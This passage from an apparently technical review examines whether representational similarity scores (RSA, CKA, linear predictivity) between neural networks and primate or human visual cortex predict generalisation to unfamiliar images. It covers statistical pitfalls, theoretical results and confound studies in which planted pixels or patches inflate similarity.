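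They derived the broad classes from an existing network's responses to the photographs. They found the direction along which the responses varied most, split the photographs at the median along it, and did the same for the next directions. Three splits give eight classes. A label among eight carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for a label among 1,000, and each class contains a great variety of objects. The architecture, photographs and training procedure stayed the same.

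Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with recordings from two macaques that saw more than 22,000 object images, and with fMRI responses from eight people who each saw about 10,000 natural scenes. On unfitted RSA, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched macaque IT and the human ventral stream as well as the 1,000-class network did, and some matched better. The result held for three more modern architectures on the human data, and fitting the features to cortex led to the same conclusion. Because the labels came from networks that had learned from much finer information, they also made eight classes by hand, dividing objects into natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The network trained on these classes matched the human ventral stream about as well as the 1,000-class network did.

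Networks trained on coarse classes made from raw pixel values matched cortex less well than an untrained network did. RSA can therefore distinguish a meaningful division of the photographs from a superficial one, but in these data it hardly distinguished a network that had to learn 1,000 kinds of object from one that had to learn eight. As in the four-image example, broad categories account for much of the variation in the distances. Recognising breeds of dog in sketches requires finer distinctions, and a high RSA score is weak evidence that a network can make them.

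The same work supports the suspicion that trained and untrained networks tie more often in early visual areas. Training made little difference to the match with early visual cortex, and in macaque V1 the untrained network scored highest.

### Restriction of range

When scores bunch together, their correlation with any other quantity tends to become weaker, even if the underlying relationship hasn't changed. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the new correlation is:

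r_restricted = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full set of networks, and u is the standard deviation of the similarity scores in the restricted set divided by their standard deviation in the full set. Suppose similarity and OOD accuracy correlate at 0.6 across a wide range of networks. If researchers then test only good networks, whose scores are a third as spread out, u is 1/3 and the correlation falls to 0.24. Similarity then accounts for 6% of the variance in OOD accuracy, down from 36%.

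Measurement error weakens the correlation further, especially among the good networks. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 in the full set and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.03. In the full set, the error lowers the correlation only from 0.6 to about 0.57. Among the good networks, the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.033, about the same as the error, and the correlation drops from 0.24 to about 0.18.

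The estimate is also unstable when there are few networks. With nine, an observed correlation of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.78, which is too wide to show whether the true correlation is positive or negative. With 155 independent networks the interval would be about 0.09 to 0.38, though many published networks are closely related and add less information than independent ones.

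Across the nine networks that Storrs and colleagues tested, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the match to human IT was −0.38 before fitting and 0.32 after, and neither value was significant. The team cites earlier work in which accuracy and the match to IT rose together among weaker networks, but not among the most accurate ones. There could therefore be a strong correlation across a wider range of networks even if there is none among good ones.

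A wide range of scores, by contrast, can make similarity look more predictive than it is. If a study includes many networks that both match cortex poorly and generalise poorly, the gap between them and the rest can be enough to produce a high correlation, even if the score doesn't predict the order of the good networks. The Taskonomy networks could easily have this effect, since they make up more than half of the 47 that Höfling and colleagues tested. Someone choosing between two modern networks needs the correlation within the good group. Studies that relate similarity to OOD accuracy should report the spread of the scores and check whether the trend holds without the weakest networks.

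### Patterns across several regions

Höfling and colleagues have a reply to the problem of tied scores, which is to look at how a network scores across many regions at once. V1 in one person resembles V1 in another most closely, V2 somewhat less, and later regions less still. The team calls such a list of scores an alignment pattern. For a region r and N target regions, it is:

pattern of r = [score(r, region 1), score(r, region 2), …, score(r, region N)]

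They computed these patterns by comparing each region in one person with all 19 regions in another, and found them very consistent from person to person. They then took the network layer that best matched a region, scored it against the same 19 regions, and correlated those scores with the region's pattern. A layer that matched the later regions as well as it matched V1 would have the wrong pattern, even if its V1 score was high.

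Networks with tied scores on a single region often had clearly different patterns. No network reproduced the human patterns as well as another human brain did, and V-JEPA 2, which led on ordinary scores, reproduced them poorly for most regions. Requiring a network to be equivalent to the best on both score and pattern left far fewer candidates in most regions.

Other evidence also suggests that different regions provide separate information. Storrs and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well a network matched V1 and how well it matched IT, but they tested only nine networks and could have missed a moderate one. Sartzetaki and colleagues found that networks' scores differed for different reasons in early and late regions.

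The patterns are less certain to reflect a basic property of the brain in the areas that matter most for recognising objects. Höfling and colleagues compared the patterns with a map of the nerve-fibre connections between regions, averaged over 1,065 people. The agreement was above chance in six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, but not in V4 or the later ventral areas. The patterns show that networks with tied scores can differ in how they relate to cortex. Those differences would help predict generalisation only if they also tracked accuracy on unfamiliar images, which Höfling and colleagues did not measure.

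## What a shared geometry does and does not fix about answers to new images

A similarity score describes responses only to the images in one experiment, not to the new images that test generalisation. The simplest way to connect the score to generalisation is to put a linear readout on top of the responses, because an exact formula then gives the readout's answer to any new image.

### From inner products to an answer

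Suppose a system responds to an image x with a list of numbers φ(x), and a readout has to label each image as a dog (+1) or a car (−1). Ridge regression, a standard way to fit such a readout, chooses the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·φ(xᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the label of training image i, and λ is a positive number that penalises large weights. Any part of w perpendicular to all the training responses would increase the penalty without changing a single answer on the training images. The best w has no such part, so it is a weighted sum of the training responses, w = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ). Substituting this into the expression and minimising gives α = (K + λI)⁻¹y. The answer to a new image x* is then

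f(x*) = k(x*, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y

K is the table of inner products among the training images X, k(x*, X) is the list of inner products between the new image x* and each training image, and I is the identity matrix.

The responses enter this formula only through their inner products. If two systems have the same K and k(x*, X), readouts trained on them will give the same answer, whatever the labels are. If the readout can also add a constant, the systems only need to match in the Euclidean distances among the training images and the new image, which an RDM can hold. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a shared geometry to matter for behaviour.

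However, a comparison on familiar images measures only K, and K alone does not limit the answer to a new image. If the training responses are linearly independent, as they can be when a layer has more units than there are images, every list of values for k(x*, X) corresponds to some response to the new image, so the readout could give any answer while K stayed the same.

This is less of a problem for new photographs from the same collection, since two systems that agree on a large random sample of it will probably agree on the next photograph. But their agreement on that sample is little evidence that they will agree on a sketch.

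### Two encoders that agree on every photograph

This can go wrong, for example, with a shape encoder and a texture encoder. Each has one unit for dogs and one for cars, but the shape encoder relies on an object's outline and the texture encoder on its surface.

| Image | Shape encoder | Texture encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Car photo | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dog shape with car texture | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

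Each photo has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so K is the identity matrix for both encoders. With λ = 1, (K + λI)⁻¹y is (½, −½) for both. For the mixed image, k(x*, X) is (1, 0) in the shape encoder and (0, 1) in the texture encoder. The readout is therefore +½ (dog) from the shape encoder and −½ (car) from the texture encoder.

Adding more photographs won't distinguish the two encoders as long as every dog has a dog's texture and every car has a car's. The encoders respond identically to all such photographs, so RSA, CKA and linear predictivity all give perfect scores. Adding the mixed image reveals the difference, because its distance from the dog photo is 0 in the shape encoder and √2 in the texture encoder. To compare a model with cortex in this way, researchers need recordings of cortical responses to such mixed images. These encoders are invented, but researchers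 have also built networks that match IT using a patch planted in the images.

RSA with Spearman's correlation doesn't even fix K very tightly. Take the earlier images of dogs and cars on grass and on road. Suppose system P responds to the object with ±3 and to the background with ±1, while system Q responds with ±1.1 and ±1. Both systems rank the distances in the same order, so their RSA score is 1. Now train a readout on just the dog on grass and the car on road, with λ close to zero, and test it on the dog on road. If a is the strength of the object and b the strength of the background, the answer is

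f = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

This is 0.8 for P and about 0.1 for Q. Both readouts choose "dog", but Q's value is so close to zero that a little noise could reverse its choice. The score was perfect even though the comparison included the dog on road.

### Tests on pairs of networks

Real networks often share architectures, training images and training procedures, so those that respond similarly to familiar inputs may also behave similarly on unfamiliar ones. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) checked this by comparing networks with each other.

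They worked with groups of 100 networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. In each group, the reference was the network with the highest accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. For every other network, they measured how much its responses to familiar inputs differed from the reference's and how far its accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs fell below the reference's. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these two differences and averaged it over layers. This resembles comparing networks with cortex, except that the best network takes the place of cortex.

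The study used two measures besides CKA. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one network's responses to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. PWCCA finds the directions along which the two networks' responses correlate best and takes a weighted average of those correlations.

| Networks | Unfamiliar inputs | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, different fine-tuning | HANS sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
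| BERT medium, different pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT medium, different pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14, different training runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | n/a |

The clear success was in a language test of BERT, a model fine-tuned here to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The test used HANS sentence pairs, which test whether a model relies on the two sentences sharing words. All three measures detected differences in HANS accuracy without using any HANS sentences. No measure did well on the two BERT medium tests or the image test, which Ding and colleagues together call a challenge set. In the image test, the correlations were close to zero. The networks had learned to classify small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images were the same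 kind of photographs with 19 types of corruption, such as noise or reduced contrast.

Part of the explanation may be that the networks differed too little. HANS accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and Ding and colleagues note that accuracy varied less in the challenge set. This is restriction of range again, and a group with several architectures might give a higher correlation. In other respects, the test was much easier than one with cortex, because Ding and colleagues had every unit in every layer, with no measurement noise.

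The correlations may also be weak because images with similar pixels tend to produce similar responses in almost any network, especially in the early layers. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, and the CKA between their first layers was 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95.

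Their remedy is to subtract the similarity that the pixels can account for:

K_adjusted = K − αK₀

K₀ is the same table computed from the raw pixels, and α is the coefficient that makes the remainder smallest. After the adjustment, the trained pair scored higher than the scrambled pair, as expected (0.72 versus 0.43).

Cui and colleagues then repeated the corrupted-image test with 50 ResNet-18 networks. The average correlation with differences in accuracy rose from 0.139 to 0.145. The gain was largest for reduced contrast (15% in relative terms) and smallest for zoom blur (1%). The pixels are a confounder, but they explain very little of why the link with OOD accuracy is weak.

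The correlation with differences in ordinary test accuracy was also only 0.16 to 0.17, so the weak result isn't limited to unfamiliar images. All 50 networks scored about 89% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, which left very little variation to predict.

### An improvement on the challenge set, for sentences

Most similarity measures compare one layer at a time. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combine several layers before comparing networks. For each layer, they turn the table of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk, in which steps between more similar inputs are more likely. They then multiply the tables for different layers. With two layers, a step from input i to input j is likely only if some third input is close to i in one layer and close to j in the other. Multiplying the tables tends to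 weaken similarities that appear in only one layer and keeps those that several layers share. AD-CKA is the CKA between the combined tables of two networks.

On the language part of the challenge set, AD-CKA reached a Spearman correlation of 0.41 on the antonym test and 0.20 on the numerical test, compared with earlier bests of 0.24 and 0.12. The table in *From Layers to Networks* labels the AD-CKA figures as Kendall's tau, but its entries for the older measures match those of Ding and colleagues only if the Spearman and Kendall labels are swapped.

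Both results concern BERT. For vision, Khandait and Gerken tested how well similarity tracks differences in accuracy on familiar photographs, using ten training runs of each of four architectures. AD-CKA did worse than ordinary CKA on the two ResNets (0.17 against 0.36 on ResNet-18, and 0.06 against 0.16 on ResNet-101), but better on the two VGG networks. RSA ranged from 0.24 on VGG-11 to −0.35 on VGG-19. These figures are imprecise because each architecture provides only 45 pairs, and each network appears in nine of them. They give no strong reason to expect the improvement on sentences to extend to sketches.

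### Why easy features dominate the distances

A network can use two features equally well and still devote far more of its response to one of them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* with a small network trained to identify two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. After training, the network identified both perfectly on held-out data.

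They measured the strength of a feature by how much of the variance in the network's responses it explains:

R² = 1 − (variance left after predicting the responses from the feature) / (total variance)

The easy feature explained far more of the variance in the second-to-last layer than the hard one did. A plot of the two directions along which the responses varied most showed two clusters that matched the value of the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one. Someone looking only at that plot could conclude that the network had learned just the easy task.

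The order of learning accounts for part of the difference. Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. The team then counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, since a network can build the hard feature out of simpler parts. With this broader count, the gap disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first but stayed large if the network had learned both features together. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in image networks and transformers, though some combinations of architecture, training method and task weakened or reversed them.

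A simple calculation shows what this does to a similarity score. Suppose two networks share an easy feature with a strength of 3, and each also has a hard feature with a strength of 1. The two hard features are unrelated to each other and to the easy one, and each feature has the value +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest. The CKA between the networks is

CKA = 3⁴ / (3⁴ + 1⁴) = 81/82 ≈ 0.99

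The networks share only the easy feature, yet they look almost identical. If recognising a sketch depends on the hard feature, a readout could do well on one network and be at chance on the other.

Ding and colleagues found the same weakness in a trained BERT model. They removed directions from its last layer, starting with those along which it varied least, and compared the result with the original. The CKA distance exceeded the usual distance between two training runs only after 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a linear readout's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance exceeded its usual distance between runs with 85% of the directions removed and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA did so with 55% removed and accuracy at 75%.

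PWCCA is more sensitive here because it gives less extra weight to the strong directions, but it is also sensitive to differences that don't matter. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different random seeds was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. A measure for predicting generalisation has to detect weak features that affect behaviour and ignore noise, and it is hard to know in advance which weak features affect behaviour.

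### The same answers from different geometries

So far the problem has been that similar geometries can go with different answers. Networks can also give identical answers with very different geometries. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps:

hidden responses: h = W₁x

output: y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

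For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, for new inputs as well as old ones, because Q and its inverse cancel. But the hidden responses h become Qh, and their inner products generally change unless Q is a rotation or reflection. The team used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden responses in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs on the training data.

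The analysis also covers new data, where the shape-texture problem appears in a more general form. Training inputs usually vary along only some of the possible directions. The first-layer weights for the other directions have no effect on the responses to training inputs, so they can take any value without changing K. If a second set of inputs varies along those directions, those weights do affect the responses. Braun and colleagues therefore prove that the hidden responses to the training data give no information about how well such a network can do on the second set.

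Some solutions are much less free. If a network solves the task with the smallest possible hidden responses and output weights, its table of inner products is unique, and the training data determine it completely. The team calls such responses task-specific. Robustness to noise in the weights favours exactly these solutions, because with suitably scaled noise the expected error is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

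where the columns of X are now the P training inputs and c does not depend on the solution. Larger hidden responses or output weights amplify the noise, so the smallest ones are best. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not have this effect, since it depends only on the product W₂W₁, which many geometries share.

This could be relevant to the brain, where the strengths of connections between neurons fluctuate. If both cortex and a trained network have had to cope with noisy connections, their geometries may reflect the task more closely than the theory requires in general. Even then, networks that compute the same function can have different geometries. Minimising the size of the weights gives one unique table, minimising the size of the hidden responses gives another, and the two match imperfectly under RSA.

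Braun and colleagues repeated some of this with nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits. They changed the hidden responses to 1,024 images until these formed a picture of two elephants, while every predicted label on the training set stayed the same. Other changes, such as duplicating units or adding units with no effect on the output, left the network's function unchanged but made it more sensitive to noise in the weights. These networks were deliberately constructed, and ordinary training tends to favour solutions with small weights. The results prove that networks with the same function can have different geometries, but they don't show how common this is in networks that people use.

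### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that difficult tasks leave much less room for such differences. Networks can solve an easy task in many unrelated ways, but a hard task rules out most of those ways. If this is right, networks that learn to recognise a great variety of objects should come to resemble each other, and perhaps cortex too.

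They prove a version of this idea using two kinds of agreement. Two layers are weakly aligned if multiplying one layer's responses by a fixed matrix and adding a constant gives the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from scaling. Weak alignment normally allows a rotation that mixes all the units. But mixing them before a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which sets every negative response to zero, generally changes the output in a way that no weighted sum can undo. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the step, the units that the task uses must match individually.

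The theorem gives a lower bound:

share of matching units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of units that must act nonlinearly for any network of that design to solve the task to a given accuracy. Harder tasks have a larger m. If a task needs at least 600 such units and the layer has 1,000 units, at least 60% of the layer's units must match.

A further theorem works backwards through the network: if the last of the compared layers is weakly aligned, each earlier layer is strongly aligned too. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It requires the layers to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates what others already do. It can also fail for some weights, but they form a set with zero volume in the space of all possible weights. Versions of both theorems also allow for small errors.

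The argument depends heavily on these conditions. Nobody has measured m for a typical vision network, and Yamins and Nayebi only suggest that it may be a moderate or large share of the layer's width. They speculate that brains are close to minimal because redundant neurons would waste energy. The exceptional cases have zero volume, but training could still favour them because it does not pick weights evenly from all possibilities. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it would, but leave the question open.

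The theorems have a more basic limitation for sketches. They compare two networks on a fixed set of inputs, and if a task contains only photographs, shape and texture may be interchangeable. The shape and texture encoders match perfectly, unit by unit, on every photograph. More varied photographs would help only if some of them separated the two features. On this view, a network trained on images in which shape and texture disagree should have fewer ways to solve its task, so agreement between such networks would be more informative.

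The theorems also don't guarantee a high RSA or CKA score. Replacing a unit with nine copies of itself has the same effect on Euclidean distances as tripling its response, but adds no information. Two networks can therefore contain the same features and still have very different RDMs. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing this redundancy before computing the distances. They also predict that, among networks that perform well, ridge regression scores should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. A 2024 comparison by Bo and colleagues found the opposite, which they attribute to the many untrained and poorly performing networks in its sample. The prediction still needs to be tested on networks that all perform the task well.

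Contravariance and the results of Braun and colleagues can be reconciled fairly easily, because contravariance concerns networks with almost no freedom in how they solve their task, whereas the elephant-shaped responses come from networks with plenty. Which of them better describes current vision models depends on how much of that freedom remains after training, which is an empirical question.

### Comparing circuits instead of responses

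If different computations can produce the same responses to photographs, one could compare the computations directly. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing circuits. A circuit is the small set of units and connections that produces a network's answer for a particular class. If a network recognises dogs in photographs and paintings through the same circuit, it may well use that circuit on sketches too.

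For two kinds of images, they extract a circuit for each of c classes and compute the similarity Sᵢⱼ between the circuit for class i on one kind and the circuit for class j on the other. The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ

CAS is high when a network uses the same circuit for a class in both kinds of image and different circuits for different classes. For instance, if the average similarity were 0.8 within classes and 0.2 between them, CAS would be 0.6. The score compares a network with itself, so it needs no reference network.

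The main test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. The team trained 48 networks, combining four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation. They trained each network on three of the four kinds of image, computed CAS among those three, and measured accuracy on the fourth. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each predictor and accuracy on the unseen kind, for PACS and two larger collections.

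| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on the familiar kinds | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Sketches were the hardest case in PACS, and CAS still reached 0.83 there.

Accuracy on familiar kinds of image is the most useful baseline for CAS, since it is easy to measure and already predicts generalisation well. CAS improves on it by 0.14 to 0.17. Both predictors probably benefit from the wide spread in overall quality among the 48 networks, which ranged from simple ones to large transformers. Testing whether CAS predicts effective robustness would require comparing networks with the same accuracy on familiar images.

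The low figure for RSA is weak evidence against RSA as it is normally used, because Banerjee and colleagues computed RSA and CKA on numerical summaries of the circuits rather than on a layer's responses. They also prove that measures based on responses cannot distinguish two networks that produce identical responses through different circuits. But the same readout gives identical answers when the responses to an image are identical, so the difference in circuits matters only for images outside the comparison.

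CAS similarly depends on the choice of images. It needs several kinds of training image to reveal which circuits stay the same, and with only one kind, its correlation with OOD accuracy dropped to between 0.39 and 0.52. The team proves that the ranking by CAS stabilises as the number of kinds grows, but assumes that it matches the ranking by OOD accuracy. The experiments support that assumption, as does a proof for the extreme case of a network that makes no errors on any kind of image.

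Extracting a circuit requires access to a network's units and the connections between them. Neither fMRI nor recordings from a few hundred sites in IT provide this access, so CAS can help someone choose between networks but cannot yet measure how similar they are to cortex.

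## How networks using different features can match cortex equally well

Unlike the invented shape and texture encoders, real networks do not respond identically to every photograph. They can still match cortex equally well, because RSA compares only patterns of distances, and two unrelated features can produce similar patterns. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, using networks that recognise objects by a small mark in the image. Some of these networks matched IT as well as ordinary networks did, even though their accuracy fell to around chance when the mark was missing.

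### Second-order confounds

A shortcut feature only has to predict the label. To raise an RSA score, it must also produce distances between images that resemble those produced by the feature the other system uses. Dujmović and colleagues call this a second-order confound. In one of their examples, one system responds only to how objects reflect light, and another only to their overall shape. Glossy balloons are similar to light bulbs in both respects, while dogs differ from light bulbs in both. On images of these objects, the two systems would have similar RDMs without sharing a feature.

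The second feature need not have anything to do with the objects. Take the earlier example of a dog, a cat, a car and a boat, and suppose someone adds a white dot to each image at a horizontal position that depends on the object. A system that responds only to the dot's position then has these distances, with ranks in brackets:

| Pair | Cortex | Dots, first arrangement | Dots, second arrangement |
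|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 0.20 (1) | 2 (1) | 9 (4) |
| Car–boat | 0.30 (2) | 3 (2) | 10 (5) |
| Cat–boat | 0.70 (3) | 7 (3) | 3 (2) |
| Dog–boat | 0.80 (4) | 9 (4) | 12 (6) |
| Cat–car | 0.85 (5) | 10 (5) | 7 (3) |
| Dog–car | 0.90 (6) | 12 (6) | 2 (1) |

In the first arrangement, the dots for dog, cat, boat and car are at 0, 2, 9 and 12. In the second, dog, car, cat and boat are at those positions. A readout could label every image correctly in both arrangements, but their match to cortex, measured by Spearman's correlation, is 1 for the first and −0.49 for the second. The first score is higher than the 0.94 of the network in the original example.

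Dujmović and colleagues use the term mimic effect for a high RSA score between systems that process images in very different ways. The modulation effect is a change in the score when the same two systems receive different images. Both effects occur in the table, and the team then produced them in four studies.

### Two functions that agree on birds and bicycles

The first study involves no networks. Each object is a point x with two coordinates, and two systems respond to it. For any two objects x and x′, the inner products of their responses are

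System 1: exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

System 2: x·x′ / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖)

In system 1, the value depends only on the distance between the two points, and σ sets how quickly it falls as that distance grows. In system 2, it depends only on the angle between the points, measured at the origin. The systems are very different, since the first has infinitely many response dimensions and the second places every object on a circle of radius 1.

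The team drew 50 points around each of two centres to stand for birds and bicycles. The centres, (1, 8) and (8, 1), are 9.9 apart and their directions from the origin differ by 76 degrees. Points that are far apart therefore also lie in different directions, and the two tables of inner products correlated strongly. For dogs and airplanes, the centres were (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, and the correlation was low. The functions did not change between the two cases, but someone who saw only the birds and bicycles could easily have concluded that the two systems work alike.

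### One pixel that gives away the label

The second study used VGG-16, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten categories. The team trained one network in the usual way and computed the median distances between categories in its last convolutional layer. They used the resulting 10 by 10 RDM as the target in place of cortex.

They then added a single pixel to every image, and its position revealed the image's category. To choose the positions, a program tried random arrangements, kept those whose distances between positions had a correlation above 0.70 with the target RDM, and adjusted them until the correlation exceeded 0.90. For comparison, they made other arrangements, some with a correlation near zero and some with a negative one. They used ten arrangements of each kind and trained VGG-16 networks on the altered images.

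These networks labelled the altered images perfectly but performed near chance on the originals. The normally trained network did equally well on both, so it had ignored the pixel. Yet on the altered images, networks with well-placed pixels were almost as similar to it as two normally trained networks are to each other. Similarity was much lower when the pixel distances were unrelated or opposed to the target, and it was low for all the pixel networks on the original images.

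Moving the pixels changed the score a lot, which suggests that the pixel networks' features in that layer depended on the pixel, and not only their final classifier. The networks started from one trained on ImageNet, so they could have kept its ordinary object features in that layer, but then moving the pixels should have made little difference to the score.

### A patch that matches macaque IT

In the third study, the target was the eight by eight category-level RDM from macaque IT for 3,200 of the HvM images. A single pixel was too weak a cue for networks to learn from so few images, so the team used a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The distances between the patch's positions were again positively correlated, uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the distances in the target RDM.

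The ordinary networks were trained on ImageNet and then on the original HvM images. The patch networks started from random weights, so their features couldn't have come from ImageNet. Without the patch, their accuracy was around chance, which is 12.5% for eight equally common categories.

With the patch, the networks in the positive group matched IT about as well as the ordinary networks did. The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the same preprint, reports no significant difference (t(23) = 0.89, p = 0.38). This result doesn't prove that the two scores are equal, but in the image-level comparison, which uses the full table of distances among all 3,200 images, the patch networks in the positive group matched IT better than the ordinary ones.

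The patch contains no information about which car is in the image, so coarse categories alone are probably enough for a high score here too, as with the animate-or-inanimate system.

The position of the patch mattered as much as in the second study. Scores were significantly lower when the positions were unrelated to the IT distances (p < 0.001), and lower still when the two were negatively correlated (p = 0.005). On the original images, all three groups scored low.

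### Placing the pixel without any brain data

So far the team had used the target's own distances to place the marks. Confounds in real photographs don't arise that way, so one could object that such a close match is unlikely to occur by accident. The team answered this objection in the fourth study by placing the pixels without using the brain data.

It used 910 images in six categories: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. The team used 818 for training, and the other 92 were the images from the comparison of human and monkey IT. They placed the pixels by hand according to the hierarchy of categories. In one arrangement, pixels for inanimate objects were near the top and those for animate ones were near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right. Pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies.

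Networks trained on five such arrangements matched human IT as well as ordinary networks did (t(28) = 0.46, p = 0.65). Networks trained with random pixel positions matched it significantly less well. Without the pixel, the two kinds of pixel network had similar RSA scores, and both failed to classify the images.

Most collections of photographs have a hierarchy like this. Dogs and cats are more similar to each other than to ships, probably in colour and texture as well as shape. Any feature whose distances follow the hierarchy could therefore have the same effect as the pixel. The result also fits Mehta and Bonner's earlier finding that networks trained on eight broad classes can match cortex as well as networks trained on a thousand.

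### Equal similarity, different generalisation

On photographs without the patch, an ordinary network kept its accuracy, while a patch network with the same RSA score fell to around chance. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will stay accurate after even a small change to its images. The studies didn't test the networks on sketches or silhouettes, and the ordinary networks might well have done badly on those.

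An important weakness of the experiments is that they depart from normal practice, in which researchers show the networks and the animals the same images. The macaques never saw the patches, so the high scores come from comparing the networks' responses to patched images with the animals' responses to the originals. When the team showed both the same images, the patch networks scored low, and RSA correctly separated them from the ordinary ones. RSA may not separate them when the confound is natural, because it would also be present in the photographs the animals saw.

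Dujmović and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how likely natural confounds are. They describe the mistaken inference from a high RSA score to a shared mechanism as "not just possible but also probable". But they also list as a limitation that their findings don't show whether such confounds exist in current datasets or explain published results. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), the team again argues that such confounds probably exist. The fourth study makes this plausible, but only a search of real datasets could establish it.

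How much a confound would harm predictions also depends on how many networks use it. If only a few do, similarity could still correlate with OOD accuracy across the rest. If all of them do, they may all score highly, and the score would barely distinguish them. The worst case for someone choosing a network is when only some networks rely on the confound, and they score the same as the others but generalise differently.

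### Evidence without planted marks

In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) looked for an existing confound in the 3,200 images shown to macaques, and suspected the backgrounds. They computed linear predictivity as Brain-Score does, fitting the weights on all the images with objects in varied poses and half of those with objects in a standard pose. The remaining images gave 168 pairs that showed the same object from the same viewpoint on different backgrounds.

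The networks received the image that the macaque had seen in the control condition and the other image of the pair in the swap condition. The swap reduced the variance that the networks explained by more than half, though it should have made little difference if the predictions depended only on the object.

This is good evidence that the score measures more than object recognition, but weaker evidence that networks and IT use different features. The backgrounds were random and the test images were new, so background features could raise the score only if the responses in IT also depended on the background. The standard pose probably also made the effect larger, because objects varied less in these images than in the full set. Even so, much of a network's score could come from matching how IT responds to backgrounds, which would help little in recognising a sketch on white paper.

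Linear predictivity would probably depend less than RSA on where the patches are planted. Eight patch positions can produce eight distinct responses, and a weighted sum can usually convert those into any eight average responses in IT, wherever the patches are. A patch network would then predict differences between categories even with badly placed patches, but not differences between images of the same category.

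Lampinen and colleagues found a related problem when comparing networks with each other rather than with cortex. They trained many small networks to report two features of varying difficulty and compared the networks using RSA. Pairs trained on the same two features should have scored highest, followed by pairs with one feature in common and then pairs with none. The scores departed substantially from this pattern because some features accounted for much more of the networks' responses than others.

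Model recovery tests a scoring method by generating artificial data from a known model and checking whether the method picks that model over its rivals. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) applies this test to simulated behavioural data, and the scoring method identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated triplets. The percentage may differ for cortical recordings, but the result shows that the best-fitting model can be the wrong one even when no one has planted a confound.

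### Is the geometry what matters?

One reply to these results is that the geometry is what the rest of the brain uses. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, compare ignoring the roles of individual neurons to peeling away a layer of an onion. It may not matter which neurons carry a piece of information as long as a later area can read it out, and the geometry shows what that area can read out. The ridge readout formula supports this because it depends on the responses only through their inner products.

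Dujmović and colleagues agree that it is useful to ignore which neurons do what, but they object to ignoring which properties of the image produce the responses. For generalisation, their objection is the stronger point. A readout from a patch network works on patched images, as the network's geometry suggests, but that geometry doesn't determine the readout's answer for an unpatched image. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* quotes a similar, earlier point from Haxby and colleagues, that RSA can't predict one person's response to a new stimulus from other people's responses to it.

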